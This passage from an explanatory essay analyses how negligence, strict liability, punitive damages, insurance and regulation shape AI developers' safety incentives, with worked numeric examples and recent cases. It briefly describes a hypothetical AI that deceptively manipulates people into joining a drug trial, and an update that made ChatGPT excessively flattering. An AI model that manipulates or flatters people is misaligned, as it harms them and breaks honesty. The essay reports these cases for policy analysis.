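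The safeguard in the example reduces the risk without removing it, so a court should compare its cost with the *reduction* in expected harm. The safeguard costs $2 million and reduces expected harm by $3 million, so a developer that goes without it is negligent. But a court can reach that conclusion only if it knows the safeguard's cost and the probability of harm with and without it, and the developer may be the only one with good estimates of these.

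The court needs to know much less under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics, explains that the court only has to measure the harm and make the developer pay for it. The developer then has a reason to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. If every harm leads to full payment, both rules give the developer enough reason to buy the safeguard.

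The rules differ on the 2 percent risk that remains. Suppose the system earns $3 million a year before the cost of the safeguard and $1 million after it, but still causes $2 million a year in expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it releases the system. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 million a year, so it keeps the system off the market.

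Shavell also shows that liability matters less when the victims are well-informed customers, because they will pay more for a safer product. But chatbot users can't easily tell which model gives the safest advice about blood thinners, and the people a user shoots, or whose medical portal an agent breaks into, may not be customers.

### Harms that go unpaid

Many injured people never sue, or can't prove what caused the injury. If only 40 percent of harms like the one in the example lead to full payment, the safeguard saves a strictly liable developer $1.2 million a year. It costs $2 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

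Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5 (one divided by 0.4). The developer would then pay $250 million in 40 percent of cases, an average of $100 million per harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's example is a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. By this reasoning, regardless of the jury's anger, bad advice in a private conversation deserves a larger multiplier than a self-driving car's crash on a busy street, because the advice is more likely to escape liability.

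A developer's own records also affect its chance of having to pay. Suppose it has bought the safeguard, and keeping records of near misses would raise that chance from 40 to 70 percent. Keeping them would then raise its expected payments by $0.6 million a year, from $0.8 million to $1.4 million.

But if every developer had to keep such records, the higher chance of payment would make the safeguard more valuable. The safeguard would save the developer 70 percent of $3 million, or $2.1 million, which is just enough to justify buying it. A developer free to choose, however, would do best financially with neither the records nor the safeguard. Courts could also avoid penalising companies for keeping good records by applying a smaller damages multiplier to them. At a 70 percent chance of payment, damages of about $143 million per harm would cost the developer the same on average as $250 million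 at 40 percent.

Multipliers don't help if the company can't pay. Suppose every harm leads to a successful claim, but the developer has only $50 million. It can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it 3 percent of $50 million, or $1.5 million, and the developer again doesn't buy it.

Negligence can work better than strict liability here. If a developer with the safeguard owes nothing, buying it removes the whole 5 percent chance of losing $50 million, a benefit worth $2.5 million a year. Shavell shows that limited assets therefore weaken a firm's incentives under negligence only when they are far below the harm. In this example, the developer would buy the safeguard as long as it had more than $40 million. That result depends on courts recognising reasonable care, which is hard with a technology this new.

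### Fines and prison

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) applies the same reasoning to crime, treating offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the state receives what the offender loses. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and fine them enormous amounts.

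If a fine is the only sanction and follows 5 percent of harms, the safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a fine by 0.15 percentage points. The fine would have to exceed about $1.33 billion to justify a $2 million safeguard, and an AI company with $50 million couldn't pay it. At the same odds, a fine of $3.5 million, like the one PG&E paid for the Paradise fire, would make the safeguard worth only $5,250 a year.

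Becker noted that offenders are widely thought to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and the drink-driving evidence mostly supports this. In Becker's model, offenders who respond this way like taking risks. A large company probably doesn't, but a founder who expects either to become extremely rich or to fail might.

Shavell points out that prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by financial penalties. An executive also can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But if guilt depends on what the executive knew, the threat of prison can also discourage a company from running tests that would reveal a danger.

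### Should developers pay for catastrophes that didn't happen?

The problem of uncompensated harm is worst for catastrophes. A company whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it paid all the damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes two changes to make developers take such risks into account.

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These activities are "abnormally dangerous" because they can seriously hurt others even when the person doing them is careful. Weil argues that negligence is too narrow because courts examine only a few precautions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it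 should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, following the best available practice may not prevent harm.

The other change is punitive damages for near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Their injuries are small compared with the harm a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might cause, so Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a way to "pull forward" the expected cost of harms that no court could make anyone pay for afterwards.

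If there were 100 warning cases for every catastrophe costing $10 billion, adding $100 million to the damages in each would cover the expected cost. If there were only ten, each would need an extra $1 billion, which might itself bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring approval before release if warning cases proved rare. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the warning cases without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. The damages would therefore depend heavily on how closely the two are linked.

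Critics of punitive damages worry that they deter too much. Suppose a court multiplies damages by 2.5 because it thinks developers pay for 40 percent of harms, when they really pay for 80 percent. The developer would then spend up to $6 million to prevent $3 million of harm. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, supports making manufacturers pay for nearly all the harm their products do, but opposes most punitive damages because they work like a ban. A company that pays only for actual harm can keep selling a product whose benefits exceed that harm. Courts would find it even harder to set the right amount for a catastrophe that has never happened.

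Ordinary strict liability could also deter too much. Weil argues that it would slow developers down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. That is true if developers receive most of the benefits, but they often don't. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a frightening diagnosis may gain a great deal and pay nothing, but the developer would owe the full cost of a wrong answer.

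Causation limits both of Weil's proposals, because a victim can sue the company whose model hurt them but not a rival whose release pushed that company to hurry. Weil acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that liability does little to encourage companies to fund safety research, since the company that pays for the research has to share the results with its competitors.

Wentworth would make manufacturers liable even for deliberate misuse, but would let them sue the culprit to recover the money. The reasoning is that a widely sold product will reach some malicious people. One commenter replied that a design change can permanently prevent an honest mistake, but a malicious user will look for a way around it. Another asked whether the policy would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The objection about malice is strong for general-purpose tools, but weaker where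 a developer can easily detect misuse as it happens, which an aircraft maker can't.

Economists also worry that victims who expect full compensation will be less careful. Shavell proposes denying or reducing payment to victims who were careless themselves. The worry is reasonable for a business that could check a chatbot's calculations before relying on them, but it makes little sense for a teenager in crisis, because no payment to the family makes up for the teenager's death.

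American workplaces offer some evidence on strict liability. In the early twentieth century, states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries on a fixed schedule, regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. Wentworth credits this system with the spread of safety devices and a large fall in accidents. But the economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mining rose after states adopted it. Miners worked with little supervision, so their employers may have found it cheaper to pay for injuries than to prevent them. An AI developer is in a better position to prevent harm than a mine owner was, because it can change its model for everyone at once.

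### Will insurers make developers careful?

Insurance can provide money that a developer lacks, but the developer in the example, which has $50 million, would not choose to buy full cover. A policy covering the whole $100 million harm would cost at least $5 million a year, while going uninsured would cost the developer an average of $2.5 million a year.

If a government made insurance compulsory, the effect would depend on whether the insurer can check for the safeguard. If so, the insurer can lower the premium from $5 million to $2 million, and buying the safeguard saves the developer $3 million in premiums. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. The developer then has less reason to buy it than it would without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

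*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares cases in which insurers reduced harm with cases in which they didn't. Some insurers wrote safety codes and inspected their customers, while others underpriced risk to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurers are most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers, since market pressure is weak in those cases and optimistic founders are likely to ignore the risk. The article recommends a narrow requirement for the few biggest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. Developers could not rely on an insurer owned only by the company it covers, because such an insurer would bring in little outside money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not pay for the research.

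Weil also favours compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by Weil and described a plan in which the required cover increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

In late 2025, however, several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that most AI risk still falls under "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They expect the new exclusions to leave businesses without cover when they most need it.

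An exclusion can make companies more careful. A rich developer that loses its flat-rate cover has to pay for the harm it causes, so the safeguard becomes worth $3 million to it. For the developer with $50 million, the safeguard is worth $1.5 million, which is still too little. Exclusions therefore improve incentives mainly at companies that can afford to pay, and they leave victims of other companies worse off.

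Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because they normally set prices using past losses and AI systems change too quickly for those to be a good guide. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80 percent of business deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. They suggest setting premiums partly by testing each system, as some insurers do for cybersecurity. They also note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Many contributors to their report work for insurers or AI developers, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

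### What regulation adds

A regulator can penalise a company for lacking a safeguard before anyone is hurt, so it can deter violations with much smaller fines than if it had to wait for a rare disaster. If inspectors catch half of all violators each year, any fine above $4 million makes the $2 million safeguard worth buying. A fine that follows only 5 percent of harms would have to be more than 300 times larger to have the same effect.

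The table shows how much the safeguard saves a developer each year under different rules. The developer buys the safeguard if the saving is more than $2 million. The negligence figures assume that courts never make mistakes, and the last row assumes that the fine is $5 million and half of violators are caught.

| Rule | Developer that can pay for any harm | Developer with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
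| Strict liability, all harms lead to a successful claim | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Strict liability, 40% of harms do | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Negligence, all harms lead to a successful claim | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Negligence, 40% of harms do | $2 million | $1 million |
| Regulator requires the safeguard | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The regulator looks best here because the example assumes the regulator knows which safeguard to require. If the safeguard cut the risk only from 5 percent to 4, the rule would make developers spend $2 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that always had to pay damages would rightly refuse to buy it.

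Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability is better when companies know more about the risk than officials do, and regulation is better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. The fourth consideration is administrative cost, which favors liability if accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident while regulators must inspect everyone.

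AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But many victims can't trace their injuries to a model, and no company could pay for a pandemic, which favours regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both is generally best. For instance, a second safeguard might cost $0.5 million and cut the remaining risk from 2 percent to 1. If developers only have to obey the regulator, they have no reason to buy it, but they do if they will probably also have to pay for the harm.

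Lawsuits can also improve the rules. Sharkey describes how this works for medicines. Regulators approve a drug using trial data, but new dangers appear once millions of people take it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for these dangers, and regulators can use what it finds to update their requirements. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that lawsuits should be central to governing AI, while other scholars would use them mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. For catastrophes, those scholars seem to have the better case, because Weil's approach depends on a steady supply of near misses that reach court.

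Regulation has often failed in practice. After a series of boiler explosions on American steamboats, an 1838 law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and local judges struggled to find qualified inspectors who had no stake in the business. Congress added detailed standards in 1852, but enforcement remained uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, a badly overcrowded steamboat with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than a thousand people. Congress didn't create a centralised inspection service until 1871.

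AI rules can also go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Computing gets cheaper every year, so developers could soon have trained equally powerful models for less than $100 million and avoided the law's requirements.

### Have developers changed their products?

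Companies have often made their AI products safer soon after a lawsuit or investigation. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, so soon that the company may have started work on them before the suit. Also in September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children, and a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents. The suit may well have sped up the change, but we can't distinguish its effect from that of the other pressures by timing alone.

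OpenAI has also fixed a dangerous product without a lawsuit. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. That August, customers' complaints led it to restore GPT-4o, even though some users had become attached to the model. Market pressure can evidently make a chatbot safer or riskier, depending on what customers notice.

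Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Megan Garcia had sued the company a year earlier, and more families had sued that September. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the company mentioned questions from regulators. The change probably lost it many young users, so the company is unlikely to have made it without some outside pressure. But it had kept the feature for a year after Garcia's suit, which suggests that one lawsuit was not enough to prompt the change.

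The Grok case is more persuasive because events moved quickly. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into sexual images Grok was posting, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Within days, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X had kept the feature running despite earlier complaints from the women in the pictures. But the investigation and the blocks came at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more.

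The strongest evidence comes from cars. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings for drivers who use Autopilot. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis, so it probably would not have made the same change at that time without the investigation. But crashes continued in cars that had received the update, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the fix had worked.

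Researchers could learn more from laws that apply in only some places. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. If a company shows the reminder only to teenagers in California, the law is almost certainly the reason. Researchers could then compare those teenagers with similar ones in other states to see whether the reminder helps.
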